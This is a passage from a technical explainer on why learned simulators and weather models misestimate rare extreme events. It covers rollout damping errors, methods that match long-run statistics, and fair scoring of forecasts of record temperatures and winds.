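| 1.00 | 0.5% | grows without limit | ever more common |

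The models in the first and last rows have the same one-step error. The model with a factor of 0.98 damps disturbances too strongly, which thins the tail. The model with a factor of 1.00 doesn't damp them at all, so its variance grows by 1 at every step, and a quarter of rollouts started from zero are above the threshold after 1,000 steps. With any factor above 1, the rollout diverges exponentially.

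If a third model's predictions are off by a random amount that is unrelated to the state and has a variance of 0.005, its squared error also rises by 0.5%, but large events become only about 2.5% more common. The 0.98 model's errors change the tail much more because they always pull predictions toward zero, and most strongly when x is large.

Over a whole run, events become rarer by a factor of less than 115, because damping also shortens events and so spreads the remaining exceedances over relatively more of them. The average wait for an event still rises from about 10,700 steps to about 390,000, and the chance of at least one in 10,000 steps falls from 61% to about 3%.

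Du and Chen (2026) give the general rule for this kind of process in *World Models with Predictable Long-Horizon Marginals*. A small error in the factor changes the long-run variance in proportion to the error, but raises the one-step loss only in proportion to its square. This mismatch grows as the factor approaches 1. In their example, the true factor is 0.999, and raising it by 0.01% inflates the long-run variance by about 11% while barely reducing one-step accuracy.

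More data reduces the error in the estimated factor slowly. The ordinary least-squares estimate has a standard error of about √(0.0199/n) after n steps, so reducing the standard error to 0.001 takes about 20,000 steps. An error of that size still makes the estimated probability of the large event too high or too low by a factor of about 1.6.

The mean squared error is a poor way to look for damping because its sampling error on 10,000 held-out steps is about 1.4%, nearly three times the rise we are trying to detect. Plotting the signed one-step errors (real value minus prediction) against the present state works better. For the 0.98 model, these errors lie along a line with a slope of 0.01, and 10,000 steps determine the slope to within about 0.0014. The slope is positive when the model has too much damping and negative when it has too little.

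Sensor noise is a common source of damping. If each measurement of x has an independent error with a standard deviation 10% as large as that of x, least squares gives a factor of 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. A model that also estimates the size of the shocks from its own prediction errors will get about 1.41 instead of 1. The two mistakes nearly cancel in the long-run standard deviation, so the share of time above the threshold is about right. However, the simulated x loses correlation with its past values twice as fast, and separate events occur nearly twice as often.

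### Slow build-ups and single jumps

In the running example, a large event builds up over many steps, so the effect of a small error in damping accumulates. Other events happen in one step, such as a robot's foot catching on a cable.

If we add such an event to the example, so that x jumps up by 30 once in 10,000 steps on average, the jump takes x over the threshold from most ordinary states. Jumps then cause about as many large events as slow build-ups do. A model that includes the jump but has learned a factor of 0.98 will produce the jump events at close to the right rate, but each will last about 17 steps instead of 34, and the model will miss nearly all of the build-ups. A model with the right factor but only Gaussian noise will produce the build-ups correctly but no jumps.

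An estimate can therefore be badly wrong for events with one cause and fine for events with another. Tracing each recorded event backwards can show which error to look for. If the state moved toward the threshold over dozens of steps, the risk is that the simulator has the wrong damping. If the state was ordinary one step before the event, the simulator's one-step distribution has to include the jump, and care over long rollouts can't make up for its absence.

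Many real events involve both gradual drift and a sudden change. A walker may lose balance over several strides and then fall after a single slip, so the model has to get the drift and the slip right.

### Why a small test error does not secure the long-run statistics

The long-run distribution of a system is called its *invariant measure*. If many states are drawn from it and each is advanced by one step, the new states have the same distribution. In the running example, the invariant measure is the normal distribution with standard deviation 7.09.

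In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) studied chaotic systems, where the share of time that almost any run spends in a region must also approach the region's probability under the measure. They trained neural networks on Lorenz-63, a chaotic three-variable model of atmospheric convection. One network learned the system's rates of change from 10,000 points and had an average relative error below 5% on 8,000 test points. Yet over a long run, it followed a path that the real system practically never takes.

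They then added a penalty for errors in the *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives that describes how a small change in each variable alters the next state. In the running example the Jacobian is simply the number 0.99. For each of three network types they compared the distribution of a long simulated run with the true one, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other:

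| Network type | Trained on squared error | With the Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network (MLP) | 19.0 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Fourier neural operator | 10.5 | 1.3 |

The plain network trained on squared error had roughly the right rate at which nearby states separate, but the wrong rate at which other disturbances die out. The second error is the multivariable counterpart of learning the wrong damping. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a chaotic wave equation reduced to 127 variables, the best squared-error model got only 2 of the first 64 such rates within 10% of the truth, while the best Jacobian-trained model got more than half.

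The theory behind this result relies on *shadowing*. In certain idealised chaotic systems, if a model's values and Jacobian are both close enough to the truth along the whole run, some real trajectory with a slightly different start stays close to the simulated one forever. But real systems also have atypical trajectories, such as one that circles a single region indefinitely, and the shadowing trajectory could be one of these. Park and colleagues therefore have to assume that it is typical. They also give a counterexample, the "plucked tent" map, for which Jacobian training produced accurate values and derivatives but the wrong long-run statistics.

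Two distributions can be a small Wasserstein distance apart and still differ greatly in their rare events. If we replace every value above 21.3 in the running example's long-run distribution with 21.3, we remove every large event but move the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of only about 0.003, or 0.04% of a standard deviation. The improvement Park and colleagues measured is in the bulk of the distribution, and how much of it extends to the tail remains an open question.

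Their method also needs the true Jacobian, which is unavailable when a system is known only from data. Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026), in *Watch your neighbors*, estimate the same local information from recorded trajectories. For each data point, they find other recorded states nearby, follow this small cloud forward, and train the model to stretch and squeeze the cloud as the real system does. They leave out the closest neighbours because measurement noise would swamp their small differences from the data point.

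Ko and colleagues tested this on three chaotic systems with three to six variables, adding noise of 1%, 5% or 10% to the training data. At 1% noise, plain training already reproduced the long-run distribution, so Park and colleagues' failures are weaker evidence against it than they might seem. However, Ko and colleagues trained all their models on ten-step rollouts, while Park and colleagues used single steps. Plain training fell behind as the noise increased. The neighbourhood method gave the most accurate Jacobians in every setting, although a rival method that matches the long-run distribution directly reproduced that distribution slightly better.

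One result from Ko and colleagues is more directly relevant to rare transitions. A Lorenz-63 trajectory circles one of two lobes and sometimes switches to the other, and whether it switches depends on a small, unstable region between them. With 10% noise, the plain and distribution-matching models were both inaccurate in that region, and the neighbourhood model was much better. A simulator would need this local accuracy to reproduce a rare event that begins at such a switching point. But Ko and colleagues scored forecasts, distributions and derivatives, and didn't count switches or extremes.

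### Training on the model's own rollouts

The most direct remedy for compounding error is to train the model on the kind of input it will later receive. During training, the model starts from a real state and runs for several steps on its own predictions, and its weights are adjusted to reduce the error of each prediction against the record. For the mean forecast in the running example, this makes excessive damping easier to detect, because the excess squared error of the model with 0.98 grows from 0.5% at one step to 4% at ten steps and 9% at fifty.

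*DySLIM* (Schiff, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes two established versions of rollout training. *Curriculum* training lengthens the rollout gradually and passes the correction back through every step, but in a chaotic system these corrections grow explosively as the rollout gets longer. The *pushforward* method treats the rolled-out state as a fixed input and corrects only the last step, which takes less compute and is more stable. Neither method guarantees a reliable long rollout. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a curriculum-trained model blew up soon after it passed the rollout length used in training, while a pushforward-trained model settled into the wrong long-run behaviour, with waves that drifted to one side.

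In a chaotic system, a squared-error loss at long lead times removes extremes, but a loss that scores whole distributions does not.

A less obvious problem arises when the rollout includes random shocks. Suppose the model of the running example draws its own shocks for ten steps, and training then asks it to predict the *real* eleventh state from its *simulated* tenth. The two paths share only their starting point, so the simulated state predicts the real one poorly. The best factor for this task is 0.99²¹, or about 0.81, which damps the state far more than the true factor does. Training would teach the model to return to typical values too quickly, and the long-run tail would nearly vanish. Multi-step training on CRPS avoids this by comparing the whole ensemble from one real starting state with what followed.

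*AR Forcing* (Yang, Fan et al., 2026) applies rollout training to a diffusion model that predicts a robot's camera images. At each step, the network receives a noisy copy of the real next frame and estimates the clean frame. The method adds this estimate to the context for the following step, treats it as fixed, and keeps the usual diffusion loss. Because the estimate starts from the real frame, it stays partly tied to what happened, which should limit the trap just described. For the same reason, the training inputs are still easier than those of a true rollout, where the model has no real frame to start from.

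Yang and colleagues report steadier images and more accurate paths than with an ordinary diffusion model, whose rollouts drifted after about 8 seconds of a 16-second run. They measured errors in position, heading and image quality. A model could improve on all of these and still never simulate a collision, so the effect on rare failures is unknown. Rollout training can also make single-step predictions worse, as it did in Singh's legged-robot audit, even though it improved predictions at 368 steps.

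Nor can it restore a jump that the record lacks, however long the training rollouts are.

### Taking fewer steps

Errors have fewer chances to compound if the model takes fewer steps. The oldest version of this idea in reinforcement learning is to keep rollouts short and start them from recorded states, which is called *branching*. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists branched rollouts among the main remedies, along with hierarchical models, whose upper level takes a few long steps.

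Short branches work well in the running example when the record is representative. When the model with 0.98 runs for only ten steps from states drawn from the real long-run distribution, the large event is 2.6 times too rare, compared with 115 times in a long run. The error is smaller because the real starting states supply most of the spread. But if the record contains no states near the threshold, ten-step branches will almost never reach a large event, even with a perfect model.

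A model can also predict a distant state directly. A probabilistic model can do this without losing variance, but it still skips the states in between. Suppose a perfect model that jumps 100 steps at a time simulates 1,000 steps of the running example, so that we see only ten states. The chance of an event at some point in the run is about 9%, but the chance that at least one of the ten states is above the threshold is about 1.3%, because most events rise and end between two predictions.

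The remedy is for the model to predict the highest value within each interval, or whether the robot fell during it, as well as the state at the end. It then needs enough examples of intervals that contain the event, and these are often hard to get.

### Matching the long-run distribution

Another approach trains the model to have the right invariant measure. DySLIM adds a penalty to an ordinary forecasting loss when the distribution of the model's states differs from that of the data. Schiff and colleagues tested it on systems with up to 4,096 variables, and it corrected both the blow-up and the sideways drift described above.

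Training still needs the forecasting loss, because a model can preserve the long-run distribution without predicting the next state well. Schiff and colleagues point out that a model that returns its input unchanged preserves it perfectly. In the running example, a model that draws each state from the long-run distribution, independently of the current state, would also preserve it. That model would spend the right share of time above 21.3, but its chance of an event in 1,000 steps would be 74% instead of 9%.

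*Data-Adaptive Learning of Dynamical Systems by Matching Transfer Operators and Invariant Measures* (Huang, Botvinick-Greenhouse and Yang, 2026) therefore matches transitions between states as well as the distribution. The method divides the space of states into cells and counts how often the recorded system moves from each cell to each other cell in one time interval. The model is then trained so that its table of transition probabilities resembles the recorded one. Both of the useless models above would fail this test, since the first never leaves its cell and the second can jump to any cell in one interval. The paper reports more reliable long runs than with trajectory matching on two Lorenz systems and on sea surface temperatures, particularly when the data are noisy or sparse.

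The choice of cells limits how much this method helps with rare events. Cells with few samples give unreliable transition probabilities, so the method favours cells with similar numbers of samples. With 100 equally filled cells in the running example, the highest cell would begin at about 16.5. A model that never reached 21.3 could still put the right share of samples in that cell.

Du and Chen build the long-run distribution into the architecture instead of penalising departures from it. Their model has an internal state and a decoder that turns it into an image. At each step, the model rotates the internal state together with the randomness in the action, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number c, and adds fresh noise with variance 1 − c². A coordinate that starts with variance 1 then has variance c² + (1 − c²) = 1, whatever the value of c, so a standard normal distribution stays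 standard normal at every later step. One can therefore sample from the model's long-run distribution by decoding standard normal samples, without running a rollout.

This removes the variance error from the running example. A model that wrongly learns 0.98 also gets larger shocks, so its standard deviation stays at 7.09. But as with the noisy sensor, separate events still occur nearly twice as often as they should, because the invariant measure doesn't determine how quickly the system's correlations decay.

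Du and Chen trained six types of model on images from 12 simulated control tasks and ran them for 100,000 steps. They counted a rollout as lost if its numbers became infinite or any internal coordinate exceeded a million.

| Model | Rollouts that survived 100,000 steps | Ten-step squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in long-run distribution | 100% | 0.127 |
| Ordinary Gaussian transition | 51% | 0.071 |
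| Trained on multi-step predictions (latent overshooting) | 34% | 0.169 |
| Penalty for the wrong long-run distribution | 44% | 0.112 |

The ordinary Gaussian model had the best ten-step forecasts but lost almost half its rollouts. The results are only limited evidence against the other two remedies, because the models also differed in how well they fitted the data, and Du and Chen's matching criteria ruled out a like-for-like comparison. The built-in distribution also has a drawback in short-term accuracy. On four of the tasks, its ten-step error was about 50 times that of DreamerV3, a widely used world model for training robot controllers, though nobody ran DreamerV3 for 100,000 steps.

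Survival is a very weak test of the tail. When Du and Chen multiplied their model's output by 1.003 at every step, all rollouts still survived, but the worst-case deviation in the average squared size of the internal state grew from 0.15 to 6.9. Such mild amplification would inflate the frequency of large events long before any value reached a million. Dropping failed rollouts also distorts the event count, because the result describes only the runs that remained stable. An analyst should therefore report how many runs failed and count the event with and without them.

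The design includes an optional reset. With probability 0.001 per step, the model discards its state and draws a new one from the long-run distribution, a jump that the real system never makes. In the running example, resets would raise the chance of being above the threshold ten steps after a start at zero from around one in a trillion to about one in 75,000. A version without resets also kept all its rollouts in the settings where Du and Chen tested it, so it is the better choice for estimating short-run risks.

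The evaluations of all these methods use distances between whole distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance, which depend mostly on common states. It is still unknown whether the methods make the simulated frequency of a one-in-a-thousand event more accurate. Comparing their rollouts with a long reference run of Lorenz-63 could answer this with little compute.

### The "kinematic, not dynamic" diagnosis

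So far we have assumed that the model is roughly right at each step and that small errors accumulate. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, argue that "compounding error" is too vague because it doesn't specify which kind of error compounds. In their view, world models continue observed motion using positions, velocities and accelerations, without representing the forces that produce it, such as friction and contact. They call these predictions kinematic rather than dynamic.

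Schäfer and colleagues tested a released DreamerV3 model of a two-legged walker at 13 values of floor friction, from very slippery to very rough. In the physics simulator, the walker's reward fell from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. At each value, the learned model was given the first five observations from the simulator and then ran forward for 64 steps, or about 1.6 seconds. For both the simulator's runs and the model's, they measured how far the body's height and vertical speed departed from motion at constant velocity.

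In the physics simulator this measure rose as the floor became more slippery. In the learned model it stayed flat within its uncertainty, so the model's walker moved in much the same way on floors where the physics simulator's walker could barely walk. The contrast remained with a policy trained across the full range of friction. At 16 steps the measure did not change with friction in either simulator, because slipping takes several footfalls to show.

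The experiment supports the claim that the model ignored friction more strongly than it supports the description "kinematic". A model that continued the present velocity would score zero on this measure, but the imagined runs scored about 180 times higher than real ones at 16 steps and about 30 times higher at 64. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the flat response.

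Another, simpler explanation for that response is that the model's inputs may not have shown that the floor was slippery, because they did not include friction and the five observations covered less than one stride. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose adding the friction value or a longer stretch of observations. They also tested only one body and one family of models.

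If the diagnosis holds more widely, it changes which remedy to try. The model would miss a fall on a slippery floor because it applies the rules of an ordinary floor from the first step. Shorter rollouts would only hide the problem by ending before the slip develops, and matching long-run statistics from ordinary floors would reinforce it. The model would need data from slippery floors and an input that identifies the floor type. Schäfer and colleagues see their account as compatible with compounding error, and the two can occur together. Varying a physical condition, as they did, helps to separate them. If the reference system's event rate changes sharply with that condition and the simulator's does not, reducing the average one-step error is unlikely to fix the tail.

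## Scoring forecasts of extreme events fairly

Weather forecasting offers some of the best evidence on whether learned simulators understate extremes, because every forecast can soon be compared with the actual weather. Yet studies published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about record-breaking weather. Much of the disagreement is about how to score a forecast, and anyone who checks a learned simulator against rare events has to make the same choices.

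### The case against learned models

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three deterministic learned models (GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather) with HRES, the single high-resolution forecast that ECMWF computes from the physics of the atmosphere. For each grid cell on land outside Antarctica and each calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Any value beyond those limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, although a single heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells.

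Over all the weather of 2020, the learned models had smaller errors than HRES at most lead times, except for Pangu-Weather's temperatures. On the records alone, HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The learned models' forecasts were generally too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record fell. HRES's error hardly grew with the margin for cold records, and for heat and wind it understated the event only mildly. (The 2025 preprint, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, had described HRES's error as nearly constant for heat too.)

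The learned models also forecast too few records. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid, with records from 1979–2019, and published the counts for forecasts two days ahead. The "HRES analysis" in the table is ECMWF's estimate of the weather when an HRES forecast starts. Forecasters commonly check HRES against this estimate.

| | Heat records | Cold records | Wind records |
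|---|---|---|---|
| In ERA5 | 7,754 | 1,084 | 2,676 |
| Forecast by GraphCast | 3,888 | 562 | 1,210 |
| Forecast by Pangu-Weather | 4,728 | 561 | 1,344 |
| Forecast by FuXi | 4,616 | 694 | 1,096 |
| In the HRES analysis | 4,102 | 1,214 | 5,096 |
| Forecast by HRES | 5,489 | 1,066 | 4,438 |

The learned models produced between 41% and 64% of the records in ERA5. Ten days ahead, FuXi forecast only 19 cold records and 38 wind records. HRES forecast about a third too many heat records compared with its own analysis, and about 12% too few cold and wind records.

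Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have a structural problem with extrapolation and produce forecasts that behave as if capped near the most extreme value in the training data. They expected probabilistic models to have similar trouble because those models learn from the same ERA5 record.

### What selecting extremes does to a perfect forecast

The reply to this argument starts from the fact that all three learned models were trained to predict something close to an average. Suppose an outcome Y is the sum of P, which the forecaster can know, and U, which nobody can predict. P and U are independent Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The perfect mean forecast is then P.

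In cases where the outcome was 4, each of the two parts averages 2, because they enter the sum in the same way. The perfect forecast is therefore too low by 2 on average. For outcomes of 6 it is too low by 3 on average, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome, even though nothing caps the forecast. The bias disappears if we select cases by the forecast instead. When P is 2, for example, the outcome also averages 2.

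The perfect mean forecast also produces too few extremes. Y has a standard deviation of 1.41, so an event three standard deviations above the mean starts at 4.24. P exceeds that value about 120 times less often than Y does. We should therefore expect even a good mean forecast to produce fewer and smaller records than actually occur, and this shortfall can't by itself show that a model fails to extrapolate. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove that the bias doesn't depend on the Gaussian assumption. Keeping only outcomes above a threshold raises their average above the mean forecast, and raising the threshold can't reduce the gap, provided the forecaster's information stays the same.

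Selecting cases by their outcome can also make a bad probabilistic forecast look better than a perfect one. Suppose the temperature will be either 38 °C or 43 °C, the local record is 40 °C, and the true chance of 43 °C is 10%. The table gives the threshold-weighted CRPS of four forecasts, which covers only temperatures above the record. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast chance of 43 °C | Average score on all days | Average score on record days only |
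|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| 10% (true) | 0.27 | 2.43 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 2.70 | 0 |

If forecasts are scored on all days, the true probability scores best, but if they are scored only on days when a record occurred, the best forecast is one that predicts a record every day. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Zhang and colleagues ran further checks to address this problem. In one, they kept only the cases where both HRES and the operational version of GraphCast had forecast a record, which avoids selecting on the outcome. In another, they shifted each forecast up or down by a multiple of its standard deviation to trade missed records against false alarms. This shift partly corrects for a mean forecast's shrinkage. HRES still did better in both checks.

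### Why HRES did better on records

Selection explains why a mean forecast falls short on records, but it doesn't explain why HRES had smaller errors on those records. Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES is a single physical run and so doesn't shrink toward the average. The Gaussian example shows that this can't be the whole explanation.

Let a single run be P + U′, where U′ is a fresh draw with the same distribution as U. Such a run produces extremes at the right rate, which is enough to explain the difference in *frequency* between HRES and the learned models. But U′ is independent of the outcome. When the outcome is 4, the single run also averages 2, and its mean squared error is 5.5, compared with 4.5 for the mean forecast. If both forecasts used the same information, the mean forecast would have the lower error even on the extremes.

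HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. Wessel and colleagues report that on heat records in 2022, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble in more than 80% of cases. A random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be above that average about half the time. HRES may have carried real extra information, for example from its finer grid. It may also have shared errors with the HRES analysis used to check it, which the same model helps to produce.

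The rerun by Van Velthoven and colleagues suggests that the choice of reference matters a great deal for temperature. They took the heat records in ERA5, kept the two-day forecasts fixed, and changed only the data against which they measured the errors:

| Root-mean-square error on the same heat records | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured against ERA5 | 2.27 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
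| Measured against the HRES analysis | 0.87 °C | 1.40 °C | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

HRES and the learned models each score better than the other against the data closest to them. The same reversal occurs for cold records, for all temperatures combined, and for heat cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a record. Zhang and colleagues had mainly checked each system against its own reference, which is common practice. They also tested HRES and the operational learned models against the HRES analysis alone, and HRES scored better. One of those models, the operational GraphCast, had been fine-tuned on that analysis for 2016–2021, which includes both test years, so unfamiliar data alone doesn't explain why it scored worse than HRES.

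The evidence of a weakness in the learned models is stronger for wind. HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records, whichever data Van Velthoven and colleagues used to choose the records or measure the errors. Against ERA5, for example, its error was 1.35 metres per second, compared with 1.50 to 1.60 for the learned models. But this result, too, depends on which cases are selected. Where HRES and a learned model had both forecast a wind record, the learned model had the smaller error against ERA5, and the results against the HRES analysis were mixed.

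### Two scores that keep the non-events

A better comparison uses models that forecast a whole distribution, and scores them on every case. For a yes-or-no event, we can use the *Brier score*. If p is the forecast probability and o is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is (p − o)². As with the CRPS, the expected score is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. But if we drop the non-events, the score is always (1 − p)², so forecasting p = 1 gives the best score.

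The Brier score ignores how far a value goes past the threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS takes this into account by integrating the Brier score over all values from the threshold t upwards:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

F and y mean the same as in the ordinary CRPS. The score equals the ordinary CRPS computed after replacing every forecast and observed value below t with t. With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast gets the same score whether the day reached 25 °C or 38 °C, but it is still penalized for any probability it put above 40 °C. The score therefore penalizes false alarms as well as missed records.

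Neither score shows directly whether the forecast probabilities are too high or too low. For that, Wessel and colleagues check *tail calibration*, which has two conditions. The forecast probabilities of exceeding the threshold must, on average, match how often it happens. And when the threshold is exceeded, the outcome must fall where the forecast's own tail puts it, so that half the exceedances lie in the upper half of that tail. In symbols, the quantity

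(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

must be spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the cases with y above t. A perfect forecast passes this second check even though it uses only exceedances, because the check compares each outcome with the part of the forecast beyond the threshold instead of with the forecast's mean.

### Probabilistic models on record heat

Wessel and colleagues applied these measures to forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble with two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 (the operational version of FGN) and the operational version of GenCast. They counted a temperature as a record if it exceeded the ERA5 maximum of 1979–2017 for the same grid cell, month and hour of the day, and they scored the forecasts mainly against the HRES analysis. At three days, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better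 than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better. Correcting the physics ensemble statistically, as weather services routinely do, improved its score by 14%.

Of the heat records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, depending on the lead time. This miss rate was 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for GenCast. The miss rate also selects on the outcome, because it counts only records that occurred. In the Gaussian example, a perfect 50-member ensemble would miss about 54% of the events beyond three standard deviations, because such events usually have an unusually large unpredictable part. We can therefore conclude little about an ensemble from a miss rate of 40% until we know how predictable the events were.

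A system can also lower its miss rate by forecasting too many extremes. The corrected physics ensemble missed only 9–16% of records, about as few as WeatherNext 2, but it forecast them about 39% too often. Tail calibration three days ahead separates the two:

| Ensemble | Forecast frequency of heat records, relative to the observed frequency |
|---|---|
| Physics-based | 0.68 |
| Physics-based, statistically corrected | 1.39 |
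| WeatherNext 2 | 1.03 |

GenCast was also close, with forecast frequencies 4–6% too high across the thresholds tested. Both learned models also got the size of the exceedances nearly right. WeatherNext 2's low miss rate therefore didn't come from forecasting heat records too often, while the physics ensemble understated them.

The choice of reference data also affects these scores. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat-record cases for 2022 and the HRES analysis contains 795,818, but only 317,268 cases are in both. Against ERA5, the learned models had worse Brier scores for records than the physics ensemble at three days, when it was night over most land, and better scores twelve hours later. Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at three days and 19% better twelve hours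 later. The two learned ensembles missed 50–52% of the station records, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The stations aren't a fully independent reference, since both ERA5 and the HRES analysis use their measurements, but no model was trained on those measurements directly.

### Further beyond the record, and other variables

Van Velthoven and colleagues asked whether the advantage lasts when a record is broken by a wide margin. They tested four learned ensembles over land in 2022, at lead times of two to ten days: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast, and U-Cast, a model fine-tuned on the CRPS. They first set each threshold at the 1979–2021 ERA5 record for the grid cell and month, then raised it in steps, each a fraction of the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's maximum (or minimum).

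At the record itself, the four models' threshold-weighted CRPS two days ahead was 18–34% better than the physics ensemble's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2–10% better for heat and 9–17% better for cold. At two standard deviations beyond the record, the two-day advantage for heat grew to 55–62%. For cold, most of the gains persisted farther beyond the record, although they shrank for three of the four models.

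The result for deep heat records rests on only 28 combinations of grid cell and time that passed the threshold, and many of these may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble also forecast such records about eight times too often, so the learned models gained mainly by producing fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases that did occur, the CRPS of WeatherNext 2 was 18% *worse* than that of the physics ensemble. Scoring only the cases that occurred favours the system that forecasts too many extremes, but it does show that the gain came from cases where no deep record occurred. For cold, by contrast, WeatherNext 2 roughly halved the tail score on the deep records that occurred.

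The physics ensemble thus forecast heat records too rarely in one study and deep heat records far too often in the other. The studies used different thresholds, grids and references. Van Velthoven and colleagues suggest that the choice of reference could matter, because they took their records from ERA5, whose typical temperatures differ from the physics ensemble's in some regions. An offset of half a degree makes little difference to an average error, but it can greatly change how often a forecast crosses a high threshold. When they used the HRES analysis as the reference instead, the three models not fine-tuned on that analysis generally lost their advantage at the heat-record boundary, though most regained it for deeper records.

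The results for wind were weaker. Two days ahead, three of the four models beat the physics ensemble at the record boundary by 16–19%, while the small GenCast was 29% worse. For the deepest records ten days ahead, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, and WeatherNext 2 forecast such winds about five times too often. Only ArchesWeatherGen kept its advantage throughout. Learned models can therefore forecast extremes too often as well as too rarely, and correcting them all toward more extremes would have made WeatherNext 2's forecasts of these winds worse.

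*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored tropical cyclone forecasts by the probability each ensemble gave to the storm's actual position. FGN gave that position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be scored. FGN and GenCast also reproduced the link between strong wind and low pressure. But at short and intermediate lead times, their strongest winds were too weak, while the physics ensemble's stayed within 10% of the reference.

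Selection may explain part of this weakness, because Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms that had reached hurricane strength. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the physics ensemble was tested on the same storms. The learned models' winds and pressures were closer to those in ERA5, which is known to understate cyclone winds, than to those in the HRES analysis used to fine-tune them. The bias may therefore come from the earlier training data. Counting hurricanes in these forecasts by wind speed would probably give too few, even if the forecasts placed the storms accurately. A false-alarm rate can't be calculated from this study because it includes no cases in which a storm failed to form.

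At longer lead times, deterministic models do much worse. Decancq and colleagues counted a temperature as extreme when it was at least two standard deviations above normal for the place and date. AIFS, ECMWF's deterministic learned model, predicted more of these extremes than the other five learned models, but only 18% of them ten days ahead and 11% fifteen days ahead. FuXi predicted fewer than 10% of them for most lead times, despite its low average error.

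ECMWF's physics-based model found more of the extremes than any learned model did, although it too forecast 15–20% fewer hot extremes than occurred. The American physics-based model found the most, about 37% at ten days, but it forecast around 40% too many. Scoring models by the share of extremes they found would favour this overforecasting, and scoring them by the share of correct answers would favour never forecasting an extreme, which was right 95% of the time. The learned models in this comparison were again predicting something close to a mean or median, so the results are a reason not to count extremes in such forecasts. The results don't show how well a probabilistic learned model would do at the same range.

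### What the dispute settles about extrapolation

The two tests of probabilistic models are strong evidence against the prediction that these models would share the deterministic models' shortfall for record heat a few days ahead. But Wessel and colleagues looked at one variable in one year, and they don't claim that learned models can extrapolate without limit.

A local record is also a fairly weak test of extrapolation, because a single network forecasts for the whole globe. A temperature that breaks the record in London is ordinary in Seville, and the network was trained on data from both. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. A harder test is to remove a type of extreme from the training data everywhere, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast that type.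 They cite one such result, in which FourCastNet, another learned weather model, forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included strong ones. Training data can therefore limit how well a model forecasts extremes, but the growing shortfall on local records doesn't prove that it did so in 2020.

### How to check a simulator's forecasts

These studies suggest a procedure that also works outside weather forecasting. For a walking robot, the event might be its body dropping below a fixed height within two seconds.

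1. **Fix the event and the threshold in advance.** Take the threshold from earlier data, separately for each place and season if conditions differ. Set several levels, so that the result doesn't rest on one cutoff.
2. **Keep the non-events.** Choose the starting states without looking at what followed. A test of a robot simulator that starts only from states before known falls can show whether the simulator can produce a fall, but not whether it produces too many.
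3. **Score every case with the Brier score and the threshold-weighted CRPS.** Compare the scores with those of a baseline, because the raw values are misleading for rare events. In the running example, never forecasting a large event gives a Brier score of only 0.00135. Ensembles of different sizes need the "fair" versions of both scores. For the Brier score with M members, this means subtracting p(1 − p)/(M − 1).
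4. **Compare the forecast frequency with the observed frequency.** The score can improve while the probabilities remain too low or too high. Put error bars on the ratio and count independent events, not grid cells or time steps. With ten independent heatwaves, the observed frequency is uncertain by about 30%, even if they cover thousands of cells. A ratio near 1 can also hide errors that cancel, so break it down by region, season or starting condition.
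5. **Repeat the check with a second reference.** Use direct measurements if possible. If the ranking changes, report both results and don't choose a winner from one of them.

If the simulator is deterministic, evaluators should first turn its output into a probability forecast, for example by fitting the spread of its past errors on separate data. Van Velthoven and colleagues cite work in which Biegert and others recalibrated learned models and HRES in the same way. The learned forecasts then often contained more information about extremes than HRES. Biegert and others fitted the correction to the same data they used for scoring, so the gains may be smaller on new weather.

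### What forecasts of up to 15 days leave open

Each forecast in these studies starts from an estimate of the real weather. Three days before a heat record, the high-pressure system that causes it may already be in place, along with unusually warm air. The model then only has to simulate the last stage of the event. A simulator that runs for years has to create such weather patterns itself, at the right rate, and short forecasts don't test whether it can.

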